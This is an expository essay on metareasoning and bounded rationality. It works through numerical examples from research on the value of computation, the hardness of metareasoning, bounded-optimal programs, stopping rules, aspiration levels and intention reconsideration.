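Some computations are useful only because of what the agent can do next. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of computation so as to cover whole sequences. As Callaway, Gul and colleagues explain in *Learning to select computations*, the value of a computation c to an agent with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the final decision from running c and then continuing in the best way − expected cost of c and the computations that follow.

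The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, and acts when none has a positive value.

Later researchers expressed the same idea as a metalevel Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. In the metalevel version:

- The states are the agent's possible beliefs.
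- The actions are the available computations, plus a special action, written ⊥, which ends deliberation.
- The transitions are the probabilities that a computation will move the agent from one set of beliefs to another.
- The reward for a computation is minus its cost. The reward for ⊥ is the expected utility of the best action, given the agent's beliefs when it stops.

Suppose the agent has two methods for finding out whether the 500-digit number is prime. Method A costs 10 dollars. Method B costs either 2 dollars or 30, with equal probability, and the agent can pay 3 dollars to learn which. The payments no longer shrink with time. A state then consists of what the agent believes about the number and what it believes about B's cost. Running A moves the agent to certainty that the number is prime or certainty that it is not, each with a probability of one half, and the reward is −10. Learning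 B's cost has a reward of −3 and leaves the agent's beliefs about the number as they were. The agent can compare its possible first steps by assuming that it makes the best choice at every later one:

| First step | Average payment | Average cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a payment now | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Run A | 150 | 10 | 140 |
| Run B | 150 | 16 | 134 |
| Learn B's cost, then run the cheaper method | 150 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 141 |

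The 6 in the last row is the average of 2 dollars, if B turns out to be cheap, and 10 dollars, if B is expensive and the agent uses A instead. Without learning B's cost, the agent's best choice is A, for 10 dollars. Learning B's cost therefore saves 4 dollars on average, or 1 dollar after subtracting the 3 dollars spent to learn it. Compared with taking a payment now, the value of computation is 41 for learning B's cost, 40 for A and 34 for B.

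### What a higher level can be worth

The agent could go up another level and look for a cheaper way to learn B's cost, but even a free one would save only 3 dollars. It could also look for a better way to do that search, but the search should never cost more than 3 dollars, so improving it would save even less. The most the agent can gain falls from 50 dollars for knowing about the number, to 10 for a better method of finding out, to 3 for a better way to learn what a method costs.

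The amounts shrink because it is never worth spending more effort on an answer than the answer is worth, and a better way of getting the answer can save no more than the effort the agent would otherwise have spent. An agent that knows these limits has good reason to stop without examining the higher levels, because even a little thought about them would take more effort than it could save. An agent that doesn't know how much effort A takes, or how much is at stake, can't use this argument until it finds out.

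The limits change if the problem recurs. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 such bets, each with a new number, and B's cost is the same every time. Learning that cost lowers the average cost of each bet from 10 dollars to 6, so it is worth 4,000 dollars instead of 4. The agent could also learn the cost by running B on the first bet. On average, this costs 10 dollars more than if it had already known B's cost, so paying 3 dollars to learn it beforehand is better by 7 dollars. Either way, the agent saves nearly 4,000 dollars on average.

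A free way of learning B's cost would still save only 3 dollars, because the agent needs to learn it only once. If B's cost changed from bet to bet, the agent would have to pay to learn it each time. It would gain 1 dollar per bet, or 1,000 dollars in all, and a free way of learning B's cost would save another 3,000. Repetition therefore raises the value of whichever answer the agent can reuse. Deliberating at a higher level is worthwhile when it produces something reusable, such as the cost of a method or a reliable place to look up costs.

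### Looking one step ahead

The bet with two methods is small enough to solve completely, but most metalevel problems are not. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. The agent compares the decision it could make right after the computation with the decision it would make now, then subtracts the computation's cost.

An agent that values each computation separately can badly underestimate what several are worth together. Suppose it can take a sure 100 dollars, or a bet that pays 180 dollars if two hidden bits agree and nothing if they differ. Each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bet is worth 90 dollars on average, so at first the agent prefers the sure sum. Computing either bit alone is worth nothing, because the chance that the two agree is still one half and the agent still takes the 100 dollars. If it computes both, it can take the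 bet when they agree and the 100 dollars when they differ. That gives it 140 dollars on average, so computing both bits is worth 40 dollars.

If each bit costs 5 dollars to compute, the agent should compute both and come out 30 dollars ahead. But an agent that looks only one step ahead values computing either bit at −5 dollars, so it never starts. Looking two steps ahead would fix this case, but it would fail for a bet on whether three bits contain an even number of 1s, because knowing any two of them is worthless without the third. For any fixed number of steps, a bet on one more bit than that produces the same failure.

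An agent that looks only one step ahead also cannot discover that deciding how to decide would be worthwhile, which matters for the regress. Learning B's cost does not change the agent's view of the two payments, so the one-step rule, which values each computation as if it were the last, values learning it at −3 dollars. The agent would therefore run A without finding out B's cost. The rule gives a negative value to any costly computation that informs the agent only about other computations.

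Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and that otherwise it stops too early. They designed a program that learns a better rule. It relies on the fact that thinking as long as is worthwhile should improve a decision at least as much as a single computation does, but no more than perfect information would. The program estimates the value of computation as

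w₁ × (benefit of this computation alone) + w₂ × (benefit of perfect information) + w₃ × (benefit of perfect information about the part of the problem this computation concerns) − w₄ × (cost of this computation).

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. The program tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those that earn the most. In the two-bit bet, with weights of ½, ½, 0 and 2, the estimated value of computing the first bit would be ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 − 2 × 5 = 10 dollars, so the agent would compute it.

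In one experiment, an agent chose among two to five options, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. It could simulate options before choosing, but each simulation reduced its score. The learned rule scored 0.6535 on average after these deductions, compared with 0.6596 for the best possible rule. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20. An earlier approximation did slightly better than the learned rule, at 0.6559, but the learned rule beat a version of that approximation in planning problems, where the agent had to choose a whole path through a branching tree.

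Callaway and colleagues also counted the time their rule takes to run. They imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. She has one supercomputer, and each simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took about one to three milliseconds, so she would lose at most one simulation to metareasoning. The learned rule led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

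They left the time spent learning the weights out of this comparison because the learning happens before the emergency. That is fair if there will be many tornadoes, for the same reason that the agent with 1,000 bets should find out what B costs. For a single tornado, the training time would count too. Callaway and colleagues suggest that people also learn from experience which computations are worth doing. But their program needs an exact model of what its computations do and what resources they use, which an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of problem would not have.

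### How hard the calculation is

Choosing the best computations to perform can itself be very hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for three tasks that most metareasoning systems face in some form. They measured difficulty by how the required time or memory grows with the size of a problem. NP is a large class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, including many packing and scheduling problems. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time. PSPACE-hard problems are at least this hard, and probably harder.

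The first task is to divide thinking time among several problems. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and has to send out delivery trucks in three cities by 5 a.m. It has a standard route for each fleet and can save money by computing a better one. With five hours, the company does best by spending three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should instead spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4.

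Conitzer and Sandholm show that this task is NP-complete even if the company can predict exactly how much each hour will save. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. They turn each item into a computation that achieves nothing for a time that depends on the item's weight, then improves the result steadily until the total improvement equals the item's value. Choosing which computations to finish is then as hard as choosing which items to pack.

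The task is easy if every computation gives diminishing returns from the start, but real algorithms often need time to set up first. Small cases are also easy. The company could check all 21 ways to divide five whole hours among three cities.

In the second task, an agent has to decide which of its options to investigate. For example, suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all, and not digging is worth 1. It has a one in eight chance of finding gold, worth 5, at site A, an even chance of silver, worth 3, at site B, and an even chance of copper, worth 2, at site C. The tests at A and C take two units of time each, and the test at B takes three. With five units, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should then test for gold, since copper could not change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Working out just the first test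 to run is NP-hard in general, even when each option allows at most one test and can turn out to be worth only −1, 0 or 1.

The third task is to work out what situation the agent is in. A robot has come to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth nothing. Trying the wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it tries either one. With time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because if it is, the gap must be a staircase. With time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen for it to land. That test can't identify the gap by itself, but the robot can use the result to choose which of the other tests to run next. A one-step rule would overlook the value of this test, just as it overlooks the value of the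 first of the two bits.

Choosing tests like these is NP-hard when each situation determines the result of every test, and PSPACE-hard when the results can vary. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend this as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern the hardest cases, and a method might still find the best plan quickly most of the time, or always find a fairly good one. One idea they list for future research is "meta-metareasoning", which would control the metareasoning. It could help tell easy cases from hard ones, but it would add another level of reasoning.

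### Planning while the world moves

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, proved a result that sounds more encouraging. They consider agents such as a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the rover can either take the action its planning program currently recommends or wait while the program runs another step. Its circumstances may change while it waits.

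Lin and colleagues treat this choice as a new planning problem, in which a state consists of the situation in the world and the exact internal condition of the planning program. They prove that the time needed to find the best policy for this larger problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the planner's running time on the original one. In the proof, they run the planner until it finishes, record every condition it passes through, pair each condition with each situation in the world, and solve the resulting problem by a standard method.

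This is compatible with the hardness results because the rover has far fewer choices. It can only let a single planner continue or stop, so its computations run in a fixed order. Conitzer and Sandholm's agents choose among many computations and can run them in many orders.

A polynomial-time computation can still take far too long. With 10,000 possible situations and a planner that runs for a million steps, the metareasoning problem has 10 billion states. Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for three reasons. First, their proof runs the planner to the end, which may solve the original problem before the agent has finished describing the question of how long to plan. Second, the agent would need to know in advance what the planner will do. Third, metareasoning takes substantial time, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between metareasoning and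 planning. That decision also takes time, which leads to a regress.

Lin and colleagues therefore built an approximate version that looks one step ahead but repeats the calculation as the agent goes. It uses a planner that keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it runs. The program assumes that the next step of planning will lower the limits by no more than the last one did, and estimates whether such a change could alter which action looks best. They also tried looking further ahead, but the prediction errors accumulated and the agent did worse.

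They tested the program on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where winds help or hinder an agent trying to reach a corner. In one version, the agent's initial policy cost 1,089 on average, while an ideal plan that took no time to work out would have cost 103.9. At every cost of thinking and acting they tried, the program did better than simple rules such as planning for a fixed number of steps at the start. In another version, thinking at the starting point cost about ten times as much as elsewhere, and the agent quickly moved away before doing most of its thinking.

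The program did poorly when the wind moved the agent while it was thinking and almost always carried it away from the goal. Planning for one to three steps and then acting was close to optimal. The program often did well, but in some runs it got stuck because it was designed to think whenever it reached a cell for which it had no earlier estimates. While it thought, the wind could blow the agent to another unfamiliar cell, where it had to think again. When Lin and colleagues added a wind along the top of the grid that gave the agent a way back, the program did much better.

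### Dividing time between planning and doing

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include the cost of the top level directly in their equations. They divide the total time t into

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ,

where tₑ is the time spent working on the problem, tₘ is the time spent planning how to work on it, and tₘₘ is the time needed to decide how to divide the other two.

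They start with a case that has no separate planning, so the agent only decides how long to work. The value of its answer approaches 1 at a rate k, and each second of delay costs c. Its utility is

1 − e^(−k·tₑ) − c·(tₑ + tₘₘ),

which is greatest when tₑ = −ln(c/k)/k. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds. If delay costs twice as much, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, and its utility falls from 0.23 to 0.02. These figures assume that the agent needs a hundredth of a second to apply the formula.

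The time tₘₘ does not appear in the formula for the best tₑ, because applying the formula lowers utility by the same amount whatever the answer turns out to be. The recommendation is therefore the same whether or not the agent counts this loss of utility, which is one way to pass Mongin's test of reflective coherence. The loss can still make the formula not worth using. In the more urgent case, if applying the formula took 0.3 seconds, the delay would lower utility by 0.024, slightly more than the agent could gain by working, so it would do better to act at once.

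When planning can speed up the work, the agent has to balance time spent planning against time spent working. Suppose it needs an answer worth 90% of the full value as soon as possible. Without planning, it works at a rate of 0.1 and takes about 23 seconds. If each second of planning raises the rate by 0.05, the agent should plan for 4.8 seconds and then work for 6.8, a total of 11.6 seconds. If it needs only 10% of the full value, it takes about a second without planning, and any planning would make it slower.

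Horvitz and Breese also calculate the lifetime value of an agent's ability to plan by multiplying the average gain per problem by the number of problems the agent will meet. This gives the same reason for investing in higher levels as the 1,000 repeated bets did.

Their approach ends the regress for the agent by having somebody solve the top-level problem beforehand, so the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. But the approach still needs a source for those numbers, such as how much a second of planning speeds up the work, and for the assumption that an answer improves along a particular curve. If the curve is wrong, the agent may divide its time badly without ever finding out, because nothing in the formula checks the curve.

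### Leaving the cost of thinking out of the agent's reasoning

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reject metareasoning as a general solution to the problem of limited resources. An agent that wants the policy π with the highest utility U(π) can instead maximise U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But this new problem has the same form as the first and leaves out the cost of solving it, as in Conlisk's series of problems. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each level is typically harder than the one below. They accept that agents can use metareasoning, but conclude that no agent can take full account of the resources it uses to deliberate.

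Every level leaves something out, but the omission may be small. In the single bet with two methods, all the levels above the question of what B costs are together worth at most 3 dollars. Horvitz and Breese even account for the computation their highest level uses, by making it constant. A higher level also doesn't have to be harder. Finding the best policy for the rover is harder than running its planner, but learning the price of a method is easier than testing a 500-digit number.

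In the alternative that Ortega and colleagues propose, the agent does not weigh up the cost of thinking at all. It works on its original problem until it unexpectedly runs out of resources, and then has to act. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent had deliberately balanced utility against the cost of deliberation. If Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose option x before deliberating and P(x) is the probability afterwards, then P is the set of probabilities that maximises

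Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x)·log[P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is the agent's expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its initial tendencies, and a larger α reduces the penalty for moving. The solution makes P(x) proportional to Q(x)·e^(α·U(x)). When α is 0, the agent keeps its initial tendencies. As α grows, it becomes nearly certain to choose the best option.

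An agent can choose with exactly these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option at random according to Q and accepts it with probability e^(α·(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility any option could have. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This is a kind of satisficing with a partly random standard. The agent never has to compare all the options, and the number of draws it needs depends on how common good options are rather than on the total number of options.

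Suppose one option in a thousand has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. With α at 2, the agent makes about 7 draws on average and ends up with a good option less than 1% of the time. Raising α to 10 increases that to 96%, but the agent then needs about 957 draws on average, which is still much less work than examining a million options one by one.

Ortega and colleagues claim that their agent avoids the regress because its search "simply stops when resources run out", but in their procedure the search stops when the agent accepts an option. If α is 10 and the agent has time for only 100 draws, it has a 90% chance of running out of time before accepting anything. It then needs another rule, such as taking the best option it has seen, and its choices no longer follow the probabilities in the formula. To avoid this, α has to suit the time available. Ortega and colleagues write that the agent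 can control the difficulty of its search by choosing an appropriate α, but this choice is itself a higher-order decision.

Their measure of cost raises a similar problem. It grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws, so a search that needs 1,000 draws costs only one and a half times as much as one that needs 100, although an agent that makes one draw at a time will take ten times as long. Drawing many options at once could save time but would take more hardware. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their measure relates to the time and memory a computer uses.

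If a designer or the agent's own physical limits fix α, the agent does not need to decide how long to search, and the procedural regress ends. The fixed value may still be a poor one. An observer can estimate α from an agent's past choices, but that estimate does not help an engineer decide how long the next agent should search.

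## Stopping rules fixed in advance

In the search procedure of Ortega and colleagues, an engineer can fix α, which controls how selective the agent is, so the agent doesn't have to decide this itself. Evolution, training or the agent's own earlier plan can fix other higher-order decisions in the same way. The agent can then act well without making those decisions while it runs, provided the rule it follows suits the problems it meets.

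### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, looked for a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. They were dissatisfied with Good's type II rationality, which requires an agent to find the best deliberation for each decision. A chess program would have to examine whichever positions lead to the best move within its time limit, but identifying those positions may take far more computation than examining them. Settling for a worse set of positions is hard to justify if only one move matters, but much easier if the standard applies to the program, which has to choose many moves in many games.

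Bounded optimality is the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given range of environments. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the range of environments, with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program l. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every l in L_M.

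V already includes the effect of time spent thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late. The formula therefore has no separate term for it. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find perfect moves in principle, but under tournament rules it would lose on time.

A machine with finite memory always has at least one bounded-optimal program, because it can hold only finitely many programs. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, the number of possible programs is 2^(2²⁶), which has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected result, although nobody knows which. Blum's theorem does not rule out a best program here, because the ever larger tables that speed up his programs would eventually not fit in the machine.

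### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and drops each letter into a bin. It has several recognition methods, each with a known running time and accuracy, and a program is a list of methods to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine gets a signal and uses the answer from the most accurate method it has finished.

Suppose a quick method takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0. The best program depends on the time pressure:

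- If the next letter always arrives after 7 seconds, the machine should run only the slow method, which is worth 0.9. Running the quick one first would leave too little time.
- If there is no deadline but each second costs 0.1, it should run only the quick method, which is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The slow one is worth 0.3.
- If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, it should run the quick method and then the slow one. It has the quick answer ready from 2 seconds to 8 and the slow one from 8 to 10, so the program is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. The quick method alone is worth 0.48 and the slow one alone 0.36.

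Russell and Subramanian prove that a single method is always enough when the machine has a known deadline or when its result loses a fixed amount of value each second. When the deadline is uncertain, running several methods in sequence can be better. They show that at least one best sequence runs its methods in order of increasing accuracy, which for 40 methods still leaves about a trillion possibilities. Their algorithm builds long sequences from the best shorter ones and finds a best sequence in about a million steps if the methods take 1 to 40 seconds.

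They tested this on a simulated sorter with 40 neural networks. They assumed that a network running for t seconds has accuracy 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. The sorter could also reject a letter immediately. The best sequence and the best single network were both most profitable at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Making the gaps between letters more irregular had little effect on the sequence's performance.

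Simple rules for picking one network were less dependable because each worked well only at some letter speeds. A network that would finish in time for half the letters did as well as the best single network when letters came very fast, but far worse when they came more than five seconds apart on average. One that would finish in time for 90% of the letters did poorly when they came fast but caught up when they came more slowly.

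### Passing the regress to the designer

Finding the best program is also a decision problem, and V does not include the effort of solving it. A designer may need a method for searching through programs, and then a way to choose that method, so the regress seems to have moved from the machine to its designer.

Leaving the question to the designer helps even if the regress does not end there. The designer can spend weeks on a question that the sorter would have to settle in seconds, and can use a bigger computer. The sorter can then reuse the answer for every letter. At six letters a minute, a sorter that never stops handles about 3.15 million letters a year, so a program that saves a tenth of a cent per letter saves about $3,150 a year.

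The designer's answer can also be approximate. Suppose the designer learns the methods from practice letters, each learned method has a true accuracy within ε of the best method with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of that accuracy is off by at most δ. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is worth at most ε + 2δ less than the bounded-optimal one. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.02. The designer can therefore stop collecting practice letters when a smaller loss would not be worth the work.

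The theorem assumes that the designer knows the running times and how often letters arrive, and that future letters resemble the practice ones. If the post office starts handling letters in another alphabet, the designer's work may be useless, and the sorter has no way to detect the change. Russell and Subramanian also accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for programs much more complicated than lists of methods. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a more recent paper on how brains might learn to manage their own thinking, similarly says that finding the best strategy in metareasoning takes so much computation that one of the field's founders eventually gave up on the approach.

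Engineers can have another program do part of the design work. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) observe in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that ordinary learning algorithms follow a fixed course and make very few choices while they run. An automated machine learning tool chooses the algorithm and its settings by trying many combinations on the data. Auto-sklearn starts with combinations that worked well on earlier data sets. Another tool, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new combinations and re-examine the most promising ones. But a person typically sets the tool's overall time limit, and Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that existing tools do not use their time in a provably optimal way.

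Evolution can produce a decent stopping rule without a designer, because natural selection favours animals whose habits work. Like the sorter's program, such a rule may fail in a new environment.

### Doubling the time limit

A designer may not know how much time the agent will have. One solution is to run a program with a limit of 1 second, then start again with a limit of 2 seconds, then 4, 8, and so on. The agent keeps the result of the longest completed run and never has to decide how long the next run should be.

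This rule wastes surprisingly little time. The runs with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish after 15 seconds, and the 16-second run finishes after 31. If something interrupts the agent just before then, it still has the result of the 8-second run, which is slightly more than a quarter of the time elapsed. In general, after the run with a limit of 2ʲ seconds, the next run ends at

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ʲ⁺¹ = 2ʲ⁺² − 1 seconds,

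which is less than four times 2ʲ. So from the end of the first run onwards, the longest completed run is always more than a quarter as long as the total time. No other fixed multiplier guarantees as much over the long term. If each limit is r times the last, the guaranteed fraction approaches (r − 1)/r², which is one quarter when r is 2 but only two ninths when r is 1.5 or 3.

Russell and Subramanian use this rule to meet a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number k, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Constant factors in speed don't count under this standard, as is usual when computer scientists compare algorithms. The standard is useful only when k is fairly small.

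A "universal" program runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, and so on. If each of those programs is exactly optimal for its deadline, the universal program can match any program designed for a particular kind of time pressure when it runs on a machine four times as fast.

In their example, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. A program designed for this situation runs the first method and then the second, for an expected value of 0.25. The universal program runs the first method twice before trying the third. On a machine four times as fast, it has the third answer after 2.75 seconds, and its expected value is about 0.55. On the original machine, it would need 11 seconds to get that answer, so its expected value would be only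 0.16. A designer who knows the likely deadlines should therefore design for them instead of relying on the doubling rule.

The rule also doesn't stop by itself. If each second costs money, Russell and Subramanian have the universal program stop once its answer is at least as good as the one the best program for that cost would have had when it acted. Someone has to work out that target quality beforehand.

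### Dividing effort among all programs

Levin search runs all programs side by side instead of choosing among them. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time. The programs must be in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so that the shares add up to no more than 1.

The search can proceed in rounds. In round i, the agent runs every program of up to i bits from the start. A program of length ℓ gets at most 2^(i−ℓ) steps, including the time needed to check its answer, and the whole round takes at most 2ⁱ steps. Suppose a 20-bit program can find and check a factor of some large number in 1,000 steps. The search then succeeds by round 30, when that program's limit is 1,024 steps. The rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 2³¹ steps in total, or about 2.1 billion.

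This is over two million times as long as running the right program straight away, and each additional bit in the program doubles the time. The guarantee is impressive for an agent that knows nothing about which program to use, but an agent that knows something should usually use that knowledge. The designer also still chooses the programming language, which determines which programs are short and therefore get most of the running time.

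### Leaving the number of levels to chance

Another rule for an agent facing an endless series of levels is to toss a coin after each one and continue upwards only if it lands heads. The agent always visits the first level, visits the second with a probability of ½, the third with a probability of ¼, and so on. The average number of levels is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2,

and the agent is certain to stop eventually, or more exactly, the probability that it never stops is zero. It can toss the coin before it starts, which tells it which level to begin at. It can then work downwards, so it avoids the difficulty of having to settle infinitely many higher decisions first.

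Unfortunately, two levels on average can still be infinitely expensive. If the first level costs 1 dollar and each level costs twice as much as the one below, the average cost is

1 × 1 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. Half the time the agent spends only a dollar, but very rarely it spends a fortune. Capping the search at 20 levels brings the average down to 20 dollars, with a chance of about one in 524,000 of spending over a million.

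More generally, if the agent continues with probability p and each level costs r times as much as the last, the average cost is finite only when pr is less than 1, and it is then 1/(1 − pr) dollars. With p at ¼ and r at 2, that is 2 dollars. Whoever chooses p therefore has to know roughly how fast the costs grow. Even when the average is finite, the extra levels may not be worthwhile, because the coin flip does not depend on whether further thinking could change the choice.

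### Aspiration levels

Simon's house seller stops searching when an offer reaches 15,000 dollars, the seller's aspiration level. In the simplest cases, a designer can calculate the best level.

Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any amount between 12,000 and 18,000 dollars, and waiting for each offer costs the seller 750 dollars. If the seller's standard is s dollars, the average gain from waiting for one more offer rather than accepting s is (18,000 − s)²/12,000. The best standard is the one where this gain equals the cost of waiting, which here is 15,000 dollars. If waiting cost only 120 dollars per offer, the best standard would be 16,800 dollars.

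The seller would lose little by getting the standard slightly wrong:

| Standard | Average number of offers | Average price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 14,250 |
| 14,000 | 1.5 | 16,000 | 14,875 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 16,500 | 15,000 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 17,000 | 14,750 |
| 17,500 | 12 | 17,750 | 8,750 |

A seller who guesses a standard anywhere from 14,000 to 16,000 dollars comes within 250 dollars of the best result, so the higher-order decision of working out the exact standard is worth at most 250 dollars to that seller. At least with these numbers, setting the standard far too high is much worse than setting it far too low, because the seller may wait through a dozen offers.

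An agent that doesn't know what offers to expect can adjust its standard with experience. Simon suggested that the standard would rise when satisfactory options were easy to find and fall when they were hard to find. A seller who started at 17,500 would lower the price after a few disappointing offers. The adjustment needs its own rule, because the seller loses money by lowering the price too quickly and wastes time by lowering it too slowly. But a poor rule does less harm than a poor standard that never changes. Russell and Subramanian object that this line of work varied only the standard and not the rest of the agent's design.

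### Plans as settled questions

People can also settle questions for themselves in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman studies the role of plans for agents who have limited resources and need to coordinate with one another. Someone who has decided to catch the eight o'clock train can then decide when to set an alarm, and a friend can arrange to meet the train. Both would be difficult if the traveller reconsidered the decision every few minutes.

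Bratman argues that rational intentions are stable, meaning that they resist reconsideration. He is particularly interested in cases where people follow a habit instead of deliberating about whether to reconsider. The traveller may habitually ignore small changes, like a slightly cheaper ticket on a later train, but reconsider on hearing that the eight o'clock has been cancelled.

To judge such cases, Bratman defends a limited form of two-tier consequentialism, in which a habit's results over many occasions can justify following it on one of them. Bounded optimality judges a program in a similar way. The danger is what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, sticking to a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman therefore restricts his account and rejects Edward McClennen's unrestricted version. The restriction seems right for the traveller.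 A good habit can excuse not reconsidering a plan, but once the traveller has reconsidered it and seen that it is a mistake, the habit is a poor reason to go ahead.

Computer scientists built Bratman's ideas into agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets through those important enough to consider anyway. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani asks what principles should govern when an agent undoes a commitment. He criticises accounts that treat this as a kind of metareasoning, and proposes comparing individual considerations that shape the agent's preferences. The override's principle has to be quick to apply, because the filter would save no effort if the override required a full comparison of the new option with the old plan.

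### How often to reconsider

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such rules. A robot moves around a grid, earning points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can vary both the world and the robot. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for the robot to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its world.

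In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which reconsider only after finishing their current plan, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had and how reliably its actions worked.

A small calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose a robot always has a target 10 steps away, each step takes one second, and there is a fixed chance during each step that the target will vanish. The bold robot walks all 10 steps before it looks. The cautious one checks after every step, which takes a tenth of a second, and picks a new target as soon as the old one is gone. In 1,000 seconds they collect on average:

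| Chance of vanishing per step | Bold | Cautious, quick checks | Cautious, checks as long as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 86 | 47 |
| 20% | 11 | 22 | 12 |

In the stable world, the cautious robot checks for changes that hardly ever happen. In the unstable world, quick checks double its score because it stops walking towards targets that have disappeared, but slow checks use up nearly all the time they save.

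A designer who knows what conditions a robot will face can choose in advance how often it should stop to reconsider its plan. If conditions vary from place to place, a single rate will do badly somewhere. For example, a robot crossing a radioactive building should pause to plan where the radiation is low and keep moving where it is high. Some designs therefore let the robot estimate as it goes whether reconsidering is worth the delay.

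### How many procedures to keep

A designer can also give an agent several decision procedures and let it choose among them. Each added procedure helps the agent suit its thinking to the problem but makes choosing among them slower. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, studied this trade-off in mathematical models of a single choice between two options and a planning problem with many steps. They found that the best number of procedures depends on how much the environment varies and how much effort it takes to choose among them.

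Suppose an agent meets three equally common kinds of problem, which need 1, 5 and 9 minutes of thought. A solution is worth 12 dollars, and each minute costs a dollar. Each of the agent's procedures thinks for a fixed time and fails if that is too short. With only a 9-minute procedure, the agent makes 3 dollars per problem. Adding a 1-minute procedure raises the average to 5.67 dollars, and adding a 5-minute one as well raises it to 7, before counting the time spent choosing. That time changes which set is best:

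| Minutes of choosing added by each extra procedure | One procedure | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 1 |

If every problem needed 9 minutes, the agent would never benefit from a second procedure, however easy the choice was.

Many psychologists describe human thought as the work of two systems, a fast one that makes more mistakes and a slow one that is more accurate. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why there should be two systems rather than some other number. They report that under a plausible range of conditions, the best design combines a fast system that does not deliberate at all with a slow system that does. In their 2017 models too, whenever two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate.

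These results show that such a division could be a good design, but they don't show that people have one because choosing takes effort. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains the same pattern by compression. In its model, an agent with a simple system and a complex one can behave adaptively while keeping the description of its behaviour short.

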